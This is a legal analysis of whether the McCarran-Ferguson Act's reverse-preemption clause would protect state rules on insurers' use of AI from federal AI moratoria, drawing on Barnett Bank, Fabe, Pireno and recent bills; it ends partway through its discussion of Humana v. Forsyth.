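# Does the McCarran-Ferguson Act protect state insurance AI rules from federal preemption?

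## What does the McCarran-Ferguson Act do, and which state AI rules are at stake?

The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law, leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states. Its central rule is that a general federal law does not override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance. Insurers now use artificial intelligence to set prices, screen applicants and handle claims, and more than half the states have issued rules or guidance on its use. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have been trying to limit state AI laws in general. Insurance commissioners and law firms have argued over whether the 1945 Act would keep the insurance rules in force.

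Suppose a state requires car insurers to test their pricing models for unfair discrimination, for instance by checking whether a model charges one racial group more than other drivers who pose the same risk. Congress then bars states from enforcing any law that regulates AI, and an insurer stops testing. When the state's insurance commissioner threatens a fine, the insurer argues that the federal statute preempts the rule.

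The case is hypothetical, but Congress has come fairly close to creating it. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1, according to *Regulating the Robots*, a column in the trade magazine Rough Notes (Hennosy, 2025). A year later, Congress had stalled and states were passing more AI rules (Levy, 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*).

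Without the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the insurer would very probably win. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Express preemption, the plainest kind, occurs when Congress states in a statute that state laws on a subject no longer apply, as it would in a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room. Conflict preemption occurs when a person cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. For insurance, the 1945 Act can reverse the result and keep the state law in force despite the federal one, which lawyers call reverse preemption.

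### Why Congress passed the Act

States regulated insurance almost alone for 75 years after the Supreme Court decided *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). Insurers had brought the test case to challenge the taxes and rules that states imposed on out-of-state companies. They lost when the Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not a transaction of commerce. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, the ruling protected state regulation and also seemed to leave Congress with no authority over insurance.

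The change came out of a corruption scandal in Missouri. *Insurance Regulation* (Webel 2005), a Congressional Research Service history, describes how fire insurers bribed the Pendergast political machine to keep their rate increases. After the bribery came to light in 1939, prosecutors obtained a federal antitrust indictment against the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, the largest of the bureaus through which insurers set rates together. The insurers relied on *Paul v. Virginia* in their defense. In 1944 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, held that an insurer doing business across state lines engages in interstate commerce, and applied the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, to the industry.

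State officials saw a threat to their regulatory powers and to their revenue, since taxes on insurance premiums brought the states about $120 million a year. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of the chief state insurance regulators, drafted a bill. Senators McCarran of Nevada and Ferguson of Michigan introduced it, and according to Webel, the final version followed the NAIC's draft closely. It became law on March 9, 1945, nine months after the ruling.

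### The test in section 2(b)

Section 1 of the McCarran-Ferguson Act declares that silence on the part of Congress does not bar states from regulating insurance. Section 2(b) applies when a federal statute conflicts with a state's insurance law. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), no Act of Congress "shall be construed to invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the insurance business, unless the federal Act "specifically relates to the business of insurance".

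A court applying those words has three things to settle:

1. Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance?
2. Would the federal statute invalidate, impair or supersede that law?
3. Does the federal statute specifically relate to the business of insurance?

The state law prevails only if it regulates the business of insurance, the federal statute would impair it, and the federal statute does not specifically relate to insurance. The U.S. Supreme Court combined the conditions in the same way in *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999). If the state law does not regulate the business of insurance, ordinary preemption rules apply and the federal statute usually prevails. If the federal statute does not impair the state law, the insurer must obey both. A federal statute that specifically relates to insurance controls, however much state law it displaces.

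In the pricing case, the commissioner would probably prevail on the first two questions. A rule against unfair discrimination in premiums concerns what an insurer may charge its policyholders, and a ban on enforcing the rule would leave it without effect. The remaining question is whether a statute about AI in every industry "specifically relates" to insurance. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal banking law did.

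Section 2(b) is a rule for interpreting federal statutes. It does not limit the power of Congress, which can displace any state insurance rule by making clear that it intends to. Because the section refers to an "Act of Congress", a presidential order such as Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws, raises different issues.

### Was the Act only a moratorium?

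Hennosy, who once managed public affairs for the NAIC, thinks the commissioners rely on "legend and lore" when they defend their authority. In a 2025 letter opposing the AI moratorium, they described more than a century and a half of collaborative state regulation. Hennosy replies that private cartels of fire insurers held most of the real power until 1944. He adds that people knew the McCarran-Ferguson bill as "The Moratorium Bill" and that its moratorium was supposed to end after 1948. He says even well-informed people wrongly believe it continues.

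Hennosy has a point about the early history but overstates it. Webel also describes fire insurers forming cartels to keep rates high, and most states encouraging joint rate-setting after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake bankrupted many companies. But New Hampshire had set up an agency to regulate insurance by 1851, and other legislatures created agencies to set reserve requirements after large fires ruined local insurers.

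Section 3(a) of the Act contained a moratorium, now expired, that suspended the Sherman Act and three other antitrust and trade statutes for the insurance industry. It was due to end on January 1, 1948, but Congress later extended it to June 30. The moratorium gave the states time to decide whether insurers could go on setting rates together. It paused federal law for the states' benefit, whereas the AI moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have paused state law. A narrower antitrust exemption with no end date then replaced it. Under that exemption, the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act apply to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. Senator Pepper of Florida objected to making the exemption last, and the Senate overrode his objection by 68 votes to 8. Congress withdrew most of the exemption from health insurers in January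 2021.

The reverse preemption rule is in a different clause, at the start of section 2(b), and that clause has no expiry date. The Supreme Court was still applying it in 1999. So Hennosy's history is a fair correction to the view that the full antitrust suspension survives, but it does not weaken the provision the AI argument depends on.

Hennosy has better support for calling the states' authority a loan that Congress could recall at any time. The NAIC's background page *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024) similarly describes the arrangement as a "contingent delegation of authority". Hennosy also warns that a court could return insurance to federal law by finding that a state has deregulated it. The Act's clause on this point covers the three antitrust and trade statutes. A state that neglected rate review could expose its insurers to the Sherman Act, but the clause would not by itself make a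 federal AI statute apply.

### What the state rules require

Most of the states that have acted have used the NAIC's Model Bulletin (2023), a template for a letter from a commissioner to every insurer licensed in the state. It calls for a written program, run by senior managers who answer to the board, to govern any AI system that makes or supports decisions in regulated insurance practices, from marketing and underwriting to claims and fraud detection. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, document how it built them, validate and retest them, and tell affected consumers that AI is in use. It remains responsible for models it buys, so it should vet the vendor and, where it can, secure contract terms that give it audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. An insurer needs more of these controls for systems that could do consumers more harm.

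Nearly all of that is phrased as "should". On the subject of the opening example, testing models for bias and unfair discrimination, the bulletin merely encourages insurers to act. Its legal force comes from older statutes that it lists, among them the laws on unfair trade practices, on the settlement of claims, and on property and casualty rates, which may not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Commissioners can also demand the program and its supporting records when they examine a company. (Whether a bulletin is itself a "law enacted" by a state is a difficulty of its own.)

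By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC's list (2026). Alaska was the first, in February 2024, and Hawaii the latest, in December 2025. The NAIC cautions that the list does not show whether each state adopted every element. Four large insurance markets have their own documents: Texas (2020), California (2022), Colorado (2023) and New York (2024). These differ considerably in legal weight. In California's, according to the National Law Review's summary, the commissioner reported investigating possible bias across several lines of insurance and encouraged companies to review their practices. California may go further. In November 2026 its insurance department asked insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop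 Planned* (2026).

Colorado has gone furthest in binding law. Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, bars insurers from using "external consumer data and information sources", or algorithms or predictive models built on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability or several other characteristics. These data, which supplement traditional underwriting factors, include credit scores, purchasing habits, social media activity, education and occupation. The statute leaves the details to the insurance commissioner, who writes rules for one type of insurance at a time. The governance rule for life insurers took effect in November 2023, and amendments in October 2025 extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans. Of the rules in force, Colorado's is the closest to the testing requirement in the opening case.

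California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, governs utilization review, in which health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether they will pay for it. An AI tool may assist in the review, but only a physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must also draw on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not on group data alone.

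### AI as a method, and the commissioners' pilot

*Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, an NAIC policy brief (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), describes AI as a tool that leaves insurers' legal obligations unchanged. A discriminatory premium is unlawful whether a clerk, an algorithm or a vendor produced it. The commissioners' case for keeping these rules rests on this view of AI. If it is right, a state rule on AI in pricing is insurance law applied to a new method, and it should pass the first part of the section 2(b) test without much trouble.

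The premise fits the Model Bulletin well because the bulletin mostly restates existing duties. It fits California's Senate Bill 1120 less well because that statute regulates how a decision is made. The same refusal of care can be lawful if a physician makes it and unlawful if a machine does. The statute is still a law about insurance decisions, but its supporters cannot defend it as a restatement of existing law.

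If AI is just one more way of doing ordinary insurance work, a broad federal ban on AI rules is also more dangerous to the states, because it could reach ordinary insurance regulation. The NAIC argued this in its 2025 letter, which Hennosy quotes, saying that the moratorium's definition of AI was loose enough to include calculations that insurers run in Excel spreadsheets.

The commissioners have also been widening their own definitions. Since March 2026, twelve states have been trying out a common questionnaire on insurers' use of AI, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Examiners use it to collect evidence, first asking how many AI systems a company runs and for what. They can then ask about its governance program, its high-risk models and the data behind them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the questionnaire is neither a certification scheme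 nor a new law, and that the NAIC dropped the name "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to reduce confusion about its purpose. Eight of the twelve states had adopted the Model Bulletin. California and Colorado have their own rules, and Florida and Louisiana are not listed as having done either.

The August 2026 papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) include version 5.0 of the questionnaire, which treats generalized linear models as a form of machine learning and counts them in separate columns. Generalized linear models are standard statistical formulas that relate, for example, a driver's age to the chance of an accident, and insurers used them for pricing long before the present wave of AI. According to the NAIC's summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, companies must now also supply an inventory of their models on request. The pilot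 was to run through September, with two further rounds of public comment, and the working group planned to put a final version to a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting.

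## Would a general federal AI statute "specifically relate to the business of insurance"?

In the pricing case, the commissioner's defense would probably depend on the exception in section 2(b). The main authority on that exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnett Bank of Marion County, N. A. v. Nelson* (1996), a case the state lost.

### What the Court decided in Barnett Bank

In 1916 Congress let national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people act as agents for insurance companies. In 1974 Florida barred most banks from selling most kinds of insurance. Barnett Bank, a national bank with a branch in a small Florida town, bought an insurance agency in 1993, and the state's insurance commissioner ordered the agency to stop selling the prohibited kinds. The bank sued, and two lower courts ruled for Florida because they thought the McCarran-Ferguson Act protected its law. The Supreme Court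 unanimously reversed.

The Court first applied ordinary preemption rules. The 1916 law gave the banks a power and did not make it depend on state permission. Florida's ban obstructed that power, so it would be preempted unless the McCarran-Ferguson Act protected it. The Act could do so only if the 1916 law did not specifically relate to the business of insurance.

Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, called "relates" a highly general word, which the Court had read broadly in other statutes to require only a connection or a reference. "Specifically", which can mean "explicitly" or "particularly", narrows it. Breyer contrasted general words such as "business activity", which cover insurance only by implication, with "finance, banking, and insurance", which name it. The 1916 law named insurance and regulated it in some detail. It let banks solicit and sell policies and collect premiums, and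 it forbade them to guarantee that a customer would pay the premium or had told the truth in an application. It therefore affected the relation between insurer and insured, which the Court places at the core of the insurance business.

Florida objected that the 1916 law was about banking. Breyer replied that a statute can specifically relate to two things, as an ordinance forbidding dogs in city parks relates both to dogs and to parks. Insurance need not be the statute's main subject. The Court also rejected Florida's argument, based on a phrase in an earlier decision, *Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), that Congress had to write something like "state law is pre-empted".

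For AI, the most important part of the opinion is its explanation of why the exception exists. Section 1 of the Act refers to Congress's "silence", and Breyer inferred that Congress wanted to protect the states mainly against inadvertent intrusion by a federal statute that described some activity in broad terms and happened to include insurance, as the Sherman Act had. Interested parties notice a bill that refers to insurance in detail, and Congress normally considers the effects before it votes. If a statute uses only general language, the state's insurance law prevails in a conflict.

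The Court gave the bankruptcy statutes as an example of such general language. Three years later, in *Humana v. Forsyth*, it also treated the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a general federal law against racketeering, as outside the exception.

### The commissioners' argument and their doubts about it

An AI moratorium looks more like bankruptcy law than like the 1916 banking provision, and the NAIC has built its case on that resemblance. In June 2025, it told Senate leaders that a moratorium is a law of general applicability that does not specifically address insurance and would seemingly invalidate or impair state laws on insurers' use of AI. The NAIC concluded that those state laws would therefore reverse preempt the moratorium and stay in effect. It repeated the argument almost word for word to the leaders of both chambers on December 4.

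Both letters give this reasoning only in a footnote, which cites the statute but no cases. The commissioners wrote that a moratorium "could be challenged in court" under the Act, and that insurers and regulators could face legal ambiguity until the question was resolved. So in June they asked the Senate either to reject the moratorium or to exempt state regulation of AI in insurance, and in December they asked for the exemption "at minimum".

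That request makes sense even if the legal argument is right. Section 2(b) helps a state only once a court applies it, and an insurer could stop testing its models while the lawsuit ran. Courts might also disagree for years. A carve-out would settle most of these disputes when the statute took effect.

Asking Congress for an exemption carries a risk. If Congress then passes a moratorium without one, insurers would argue that it had considered insurance and chosen to include it, so the intrusion was not inadvertent. The states would reply that Congress had been warned in the same letters that a general moratorium would not reach insurance. The states' reply seems better, because section 2(b) depends on what the Act relates to, and a letter to Congress is not part of the Act. But Breyer relied on purpose as well as language, and a judge who gave purpose more weight could side with the insurers.

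A harder objection is that the purpose of a moratorium, unlike that of RICO or the bankruptcy statutes, would be to displace state law. Congress wrote RICO to deal with racketeering, and any effect on state insurance law was incidental. A court might doubt that section 2(b) was meant to apply to a statute designed to displace state law.

Under *Barnett Bank*, the relevant intention is to displace insurance laws in particular, not state AI laws in general. The commissioners probably win on this point, but neither of the Court's examples involved an outright ban on state law, so the outcome is less certain than the commissioners' footnotes suggest.

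The NAIC's officers have not always kept to this argument. In Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025), four of them agreed with the letters that the House moratorium "did not specifically target the business of insurance", but also wrote that it would have overridden state authority for a decade, which is inconsistent with the letters. The piece is political commentary, but an insurer's lawyer would want to quote it.

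State lawmakers have been less cautious. On April 19, 2026, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) adopted its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*. NCOIL holds that states keep their authority unless Congress passes an Act "relating specifically to the business of insurance", and that Congress has passed no such Act on insurers' use of AI. The resolution has no legal force and contains none of the NAIC's hedges, but it closely follows the wording of the exception.

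Kathleen Birrane, a former Maryland insurance commissioner and the main author of the Model Bulletin, describes the exception more narrowly than the statute does. Birrane (2025) writes in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers* that a federal law must "expressly and specifically regulate" insurance before it can override a state's insurance rules. "Expressly" is a fair reading of "specifically", but the verb in section 2(b) is "relates", and a federal statute can relate to insurance without regulating it. For example, a ban on state rules for AI in insurance underwriting would plainly relate to insurance, even though it would impose no duty on any insurer. Birrane accepts that nothing prevents Congress from acting, but she finds it hard to imagine that it wants to unwind state insurance regulation.

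### The 2025 moratorium

The AI moratorium in section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the House budget bill, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

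The definition of an automated decision system, which the NAIC quoted in its June letter, covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or classification, and materially influences or replaces human decisions. An insurer's risk score easily fits this definition. In *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm Goodwin expected the definition to affect oversight of insurance, finance, education and health care.

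Section 43201(c) would have covered insurance but did not mention it, and its definitions closely resemble Breyer's example of "business activity". The breadth that alarmed the commissioners would therefore have put the moratorium outside the exception under the *Barnett Bank* test, and state insurance rules that met the other two conditions would have stayed in force.

An insurer could also have argued that H.R. 1 as a whole specifically relates to insurance, because section 2(b) refers to "such Act" and other parts of the bill changed federal subsidies for health insurance. In *Barnett Bank*, though, the Court examined the provision on insurance sales that conflicted with Florida's law. A clause on health subsidies is also poor evidence that Congress was thinking about insurance when it wrote a clause on AI. The argument looks weak, but a state would have had to spend time defeating it.

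Some insurance rules might have survived the moratorium without section 2(b). The moratorium had exceptions for measures that promote AI, for criminal provisions and for generally applicable laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). A state could have argued that its statute against unfairly discriminatory premiums was generally applicable because it covers every pricing method. Colorado's 2021 law and California's Senate Bill 1120 would have been harder to fit within that exception, since both single out algorithms or AI tools. Tech Policy Press described most of the exceptions as "broken", so states could not have relied heavily on them.

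The moratorium never became law. The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the flat ban with a condition on federal broadband money, and the full Senate then removed the provision in the 99–1 vote. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language by November. Birrane recounts that House leaders took that language out of the annual defense bill in early December.

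### The 2026 proposals

The next text was much narrower. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 121 of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would leave in place laws of general applicability and any state law on what happens after a model is deployed, including the use of AI products.

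Most state insurance rules would survive on those terms alone. One example is California's Senate Bill 1120, which governs how health insurers use AI tools. A bias test on a pricing model that an insurer already uses would also survive.

The doubtful cases arise before deployment. Section 121 defines a model's developer as anyone who sets its training objectives and trains or fine-tunes it, which would include an insurer that builds its own pricing model. "Development" includes evaluating a model before deployment to decide whether it meets the applicable safety or capability thresholds. A state might therefore be regulating development if it required insurers to test new models for bias before using them or to keep records of how they trained a model.

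For those rules, the state could still rely on section 2(b), because section 121 does not mention insurance either. The word "specifically" in section 121 describes the state laws that Congress would displace, so it does not make the federal statute specific to insurance.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the sponsors introduced a bill they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places its duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than an insurer needs for a pricing formula. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the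 bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

A Senate bill could go further. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating a text that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill's safety duties would apply to the most advanced models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is unclear how many state laws the bill would override. For the commissioners, the most important question could be whether it names insurance.

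### How the wording could change the result

Congress could word a preemption clause in many ways, and the four types considered here are hypothetical. The predictions about them are inferences, mostly from *Barnett Bank*. No court has applied section 2(b) to a federal ban on state AI laws, because Congress has not enacted one.

The simplest clause, a shortened version of the 2025 moratorium, would bar states from enforcing "any law regulating artificial intelligence systems" without mentioning insurance. State insurance rules would probably survive, though one could object that a ban on state law is a different kind of statute from RICO.

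Now suppose Congress forbids states to regulate AI systems that make decisions about "employment, credit, housing or insurance". Adding the word "insurance" probably reverses the result. Breyer's example of a specific reference was a list of three industries that included insurance. The states could reply that Breyer also wrote of "specific detailed references", that the 1916 law contained a good deal of detail, and that one word in a list is not detail. But the insurer still has the better case, because the NAIC reads these bills closely and would see the word at once, so Congress could hardly claim to have overlooked the effect on insurance. Birrane's version of the rule could also mislead here, because such a clause relates to insurance without regulating it.

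A carve-out could be full or partial. A full carve-out ("nothing in this Act applies to state regulation of the business of insurance") would keep the federal statute from conflicting with the state rules, so section 2(b) would not be needed. Disputes would then be about borderline cases, such as whether a rule for software vendors regulates the business of insurance.

A partial carve-out could leave the states worse off than no carve-out. If Congress exempted only state review of insurance rates, an insurer facing a state rule on claims handling would argue that Congress had considered insurance and left claims out of the exemption. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *John Hancock v. Harris Trust* (1993), which Breyer cited in *Barnett Bank*. The federal law on employee benefits exempted "guaranteed benefit policies" from certain duties on the handling of pension money. The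 Court agreed that this language "obviously and specifically relates to the business of insurance", so the federal duties applied to money that an insurer held outside the exemption.

The outcome would be hardest to predict if a clause began "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and banned state AI rules without naming insurance. That omission means the clause would not satisfy the exception, so the insurer would argue instead that section 2(b) is itself another provision of law and that the new clause overrides it.

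Congress can override the McCarran-Ferguson Act because it is an ordinary statute, and one Congress cannot bind a later one. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), which involved an 1871 law that preserves old criminal penalties unless a later Act expressly provides otherwise. The Court held that a later Congress could lift those penalties by clear implication. By the same reasoning, a later Congress could override section 2(b) without meeting its requirement of a specific reference, if its intent were clear enough.

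A separate question is whether a "notwithstanding" clause makes the intention clear. In *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993), the Supreme Court treated such a clause as a clear signal that a provision overrides conflicting ones. But the federal appeals court for the western states said in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Thomas* (1996) that it does not always read the phrase literally. Neither case involved insurance. The states would argue that "any other provision of law" is stock phrasing, the kind of general language that section 2(b) protects them from. Congress could end the argument by writing "notwithstanding section 2(b) of the McCarran-Ferguson Act".

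## Which state AI rules qualify for protection, and what kind of federal law would impair them?

Even if a federal AI statute did not mention insurance, the insurer in the pricing case could win by showing that the state did not enact its bias-testing rule "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance".

### What counts as regulating insurance

The U.S. Supreme Court set the basic limit in *SEC v. National Securities, Inc.* (1969). Two life insurers had merged with the approval of Arizona's insurance director. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued to undo the merger, alleging that its promoters had misled one company's 14,000 shareholders. The companies argued that section 2(b) barred the suit because Arizona law already required the director to check that the merger was fair to shareholders. The Court rejected this argument, holding that a law that protects an insurer's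 shareholders is securities regulation, even if it applies only to insurers.

The core of the insurance business is the relationship between insurer and policyholder, which includes the type of policy and its reliability, interpretation and enforcement. The Court also counted setting rates, selling and advertising policies, and licensing companies and agents as part of the business. A state law qualifies if it protects or regulates the relationship with policyholders "directly or indirectly".

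A narrower test came from an antitrust case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982). A health insurer had been sending chiropractors' bills to a committee of ten chiropractors, who advised whether the treatment was necessary and the price reasonable. A chiropractor whose bills had fared badly alleged a conspiracy to fix prices. The insurer invoked the antitrust exemption, which is also in section 2(b). The Court considered three factors:

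1. Does the practice transfer or spread a policyholder's risk?
2. Is it an integral part of the relationship between insurer and insured?
3. Is it limited to companies within the insurance industry?

The committee did poorly on all three criteria. The policy had transferred the risk before any bill arrived, and the insurer's agreement with the committee was separate from the policy and involved outside parties.

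These factors would weigh against the states in disputes over AI rules. A claims-review tool bought from a software company closely resembles the committee. The Court also thought that a policyholder cares whether a claim is paid, not why. An insurer could use that remark against California's Senate Bill 1120, which concerns who makes the decision.

States can cite *Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) in response. An Ohio insurer had failed, and the federal government claimed more than $10.7 million on bonds the company had issued. A federal statute put the government first in line for payment, but Ohio's statute put it fifth, behind administrative costs, some wages, policyholders and general creditors. The government relied on *Pireno* to argue that liquidating an insurer is not the business of insurance.

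The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. The antitrust exemption covers "the business of insurance" itself, whereas the reverse preemption rule covers the broader category of laws enacted to regulate that business. This category includes any law with the "end, intention, or aim" of adjusting, managing or controlling the insurance business, and that business includes carrying out the insurance contract.

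Under *Fabe*, Ohio could pay policyholders and administrative costs ahead of the federal government, but not employees or general creditors, whose connection to insurance was "too tenuous". A court can therefore protect part of a state law and let federal law override the rest.

### The case for narrower protection

In *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, published on JD Supra, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland separates core insurance functions, such as rating, underwriting and claims, from an insurer's other activities. It argues that the Act leaves gaps outside those core functions, so a federal challenge might succeed where a state rule reaches AI used for marketing, fraud detection, corporate governance, procurement or human resources.

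The firm is right that insurers do many things besides insurance, but it treats the *Pireno* factors as the test for reverse preemption and does not discuss *Fabe*. For its lists of protected and unprotected functions, it cites GAO's *Legal Principles Defining the Scope of the Federal Antitrust Exemption for Insurance* (2005), a legal opinion from Congress's audit agency. That opinion is about the antitrust exemption, and courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

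Under *Fabe* and *National Securities*, some items on the firm's list look wrong. The Supreme Court expressly included the selling and advertising of policies in the business of insurance, so a state rule on AI in marketing insurance to consumers should qualify. The nearest item in the GAO's summary, "competitive market practices that are not limited to the insurance industry", seems to be about something else. Fraud detection is probably covered too, at least for claims, because a policyholder whose claim is flagged as suspicious by an AI tool may not get the payment that the contract exists to provide.

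Eversheds Sutherland has the better argument on hiring. A state rule on how insurers use AI to screen job applicants is employment law, just as Arizona's rule on shareholders was securities law.

### Air Evac and the choice of test

Lower courts disagree about how far *Pireno* matters outside antitrust, as a dispute in West Virginia shows. Air Evac, an air ambulance company, sells memberships that spare patients any cost their insurance does not cover. West Virginia passed a law treating these memberships as insurance. The company sued under the Airline Deregulation Act, which preempts state laws related to an air carrier's prices, routes or services.

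In *Air Evac EMS, Inc. v. McVey*, both sides used the *Pireno* factors to argue the reverse preemption issue. In June 2023 the judge told them that they had "utilized the wrong standard" and should have used *Fabe*. In the final ruling, *Air Evac EMS, Inc. v. Dodrill* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia decided that the *Pireno* factors can still help when a state law targets a single practice that may or may not be insurance. The court ruled against West Virginia, holding that the memberships were not insurance and that the legislature could not make them so by adding insurance vocabulary to the statute.

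Nobody doubts that pricing, underwriting and paying claims are insurance, so a state defending rules on those activities should not need the *Pireno* factors.

The ruling also bears on whether section 2(b) can apply to a federal statute written to displace state law. The airline statute provides that a state "may not enact or enforce" certain laws, much as an AI moratorium would. Air Evac argued that this language displaced the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The judge disagreed because the airline statute never mentions that Act and courts presume that Congress does not repeal laws by implication.

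That opinion helps the commissioners only a little, because it comes from one trial court and both sides had agreed that the airline statute does not specifically relate to insurance. The judge also thought the two federal statutes would rarely overlap, whereas an AI moratorium would constantly overlap with state insurance law.

### Sorting the state rules

Rules on pricing, underwriting and claims have the strongest protection. Colorado's 2021 law is one of these rules, and Birrane places it well within the Act's protection. California's Senate Bill 1120 should also qualify, despite the remark in *Pireno*, because it regulates how an insurer carries out its promise to pay for care.

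Governance duties, such as maintaining a written AI program or an inventory of models, affect policyholders less directly. In *Fabe*, the Court protected Ohio's rule on administrative costs, even though those costs are not policyholders' claims, because nobody could liquidate an insurer without paying them. A state could similarly argue that it cannot check a pricing model for discrimination unless the insurer keeps records of the model. The argument is weaker for models that never affect a policyholder, such as one that manages office supplies.

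Whether a state rule on outside vendors qualifies for protection depends on whom it regulates. A rule requiring an insurer to vet a vendor's pricing model before using it should qualify, because the duty falls on the insurer and concerns what policyholders pay. A rule that licensed or inspected the vendor directly would be less certain to qualify. The NAIC has a working group on a framework for overseeing third-party data and models.

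An insurer or vendor challenging direct regulation would cite *Pireno* and a 2021 decision in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to protect Texas limits on what workers' compensation insurers pay air ambulances. Judge James Ho explained that the Act concerns relations between insurers and insureds, "not between insurers and providers" (quoted in Claims Journal). The Texas Supreme Court had reached the opposite result a year earlier.

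The state could reply that a bias test for a vendor's pricing score protects policyholders and has nothing to do with what the insurer pays the vendor. That distinction seems fair if the rule covers only models used in insurance, but a rule covering everything the vendor sells would probably be too weakly linked to insurance to qualify for protection.

General AI laws are the least likely to qualify for protection. A state law against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and insurance has a much broader purpose than regulating insurance, so a court would probably apply ordinary preemption rules to it. Under *Fabe*, a state could argue that a separate insurance chapter of such a law should survive, but a passing reference to insurers is unlikely to be enough.

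Texas has largely avoided this problem. According to Birrane, its general AI act leaves insurance oversight to the state's insurance department. The act's main discrimination provisions do not apply to insurance services that state unfair-practices statutes already cover. If Congress preempted the general act, Texas could still defend its insurance statutes separately.

### Is a bulletin a "law enacted by any State"?

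The Model Bulletin covers the right subject, but it may not be a "law enacted by any State", which is what Section 2(b) protects. A commissioner's letter to insurers is not obviously a law or obviously enacted. An insurer could point out that Congress used broader wording in the airline statute: "a law, regulation, or other provision having the force and effect of law". *Fabe* and *Humana* do not settle the point, because the state laws at issue in both were mainly statutes.

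A commissioner's best reply is that the bulletin does not need to be a law, because its force comes from older insurance statutes that legislatures plainly enacted. A federal law that stopped the commissioner from applying the statute against unfairly discriminatory premiums to an AI model would impair that statute.

This reply is weaker where the bulletin asks for more than the statutes require. But if those extra requests are not law, a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws might not apply to them either. Colorado's governance rule has a stronger claim to protection than the bulletin because the legislature directed the commissioner to write binding rules.

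### When federal law impairs a state rule

Section 2(b) protects a qualifying state law only if the federal statute would "invalidate, impair, or supersede" it. The insurer lost *Humana v. Forsyth*, the leading case on those words.

Humana's group health policies in Nevada promised to pay 80 percent of hospital charges above a deductible, leaving patients to pay the other 20 percent. Patients alleged that Humana secretly obtained discounts of 40 to 96 percent from a hospital owned by its parent company and kept the savings.

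A footnote in the opinion gives an example. The hospital charges $5,000, but after the discount it bills Humana only $550. The patient still pays 20 percent of the full charge, or $1,000. The hospital collects $1,550, and the patient has paid about 65 percent of it. Twenty percent of $1,550 would have been $310.

Humana settled with Nevada's insurance commissioner for a $50,000 fine. The patients sued under RICO, the federal racketeering law, which lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their damages. Humana argued that such a heavy federal remedy would impair Nevada's system for punishing insurance fraud.

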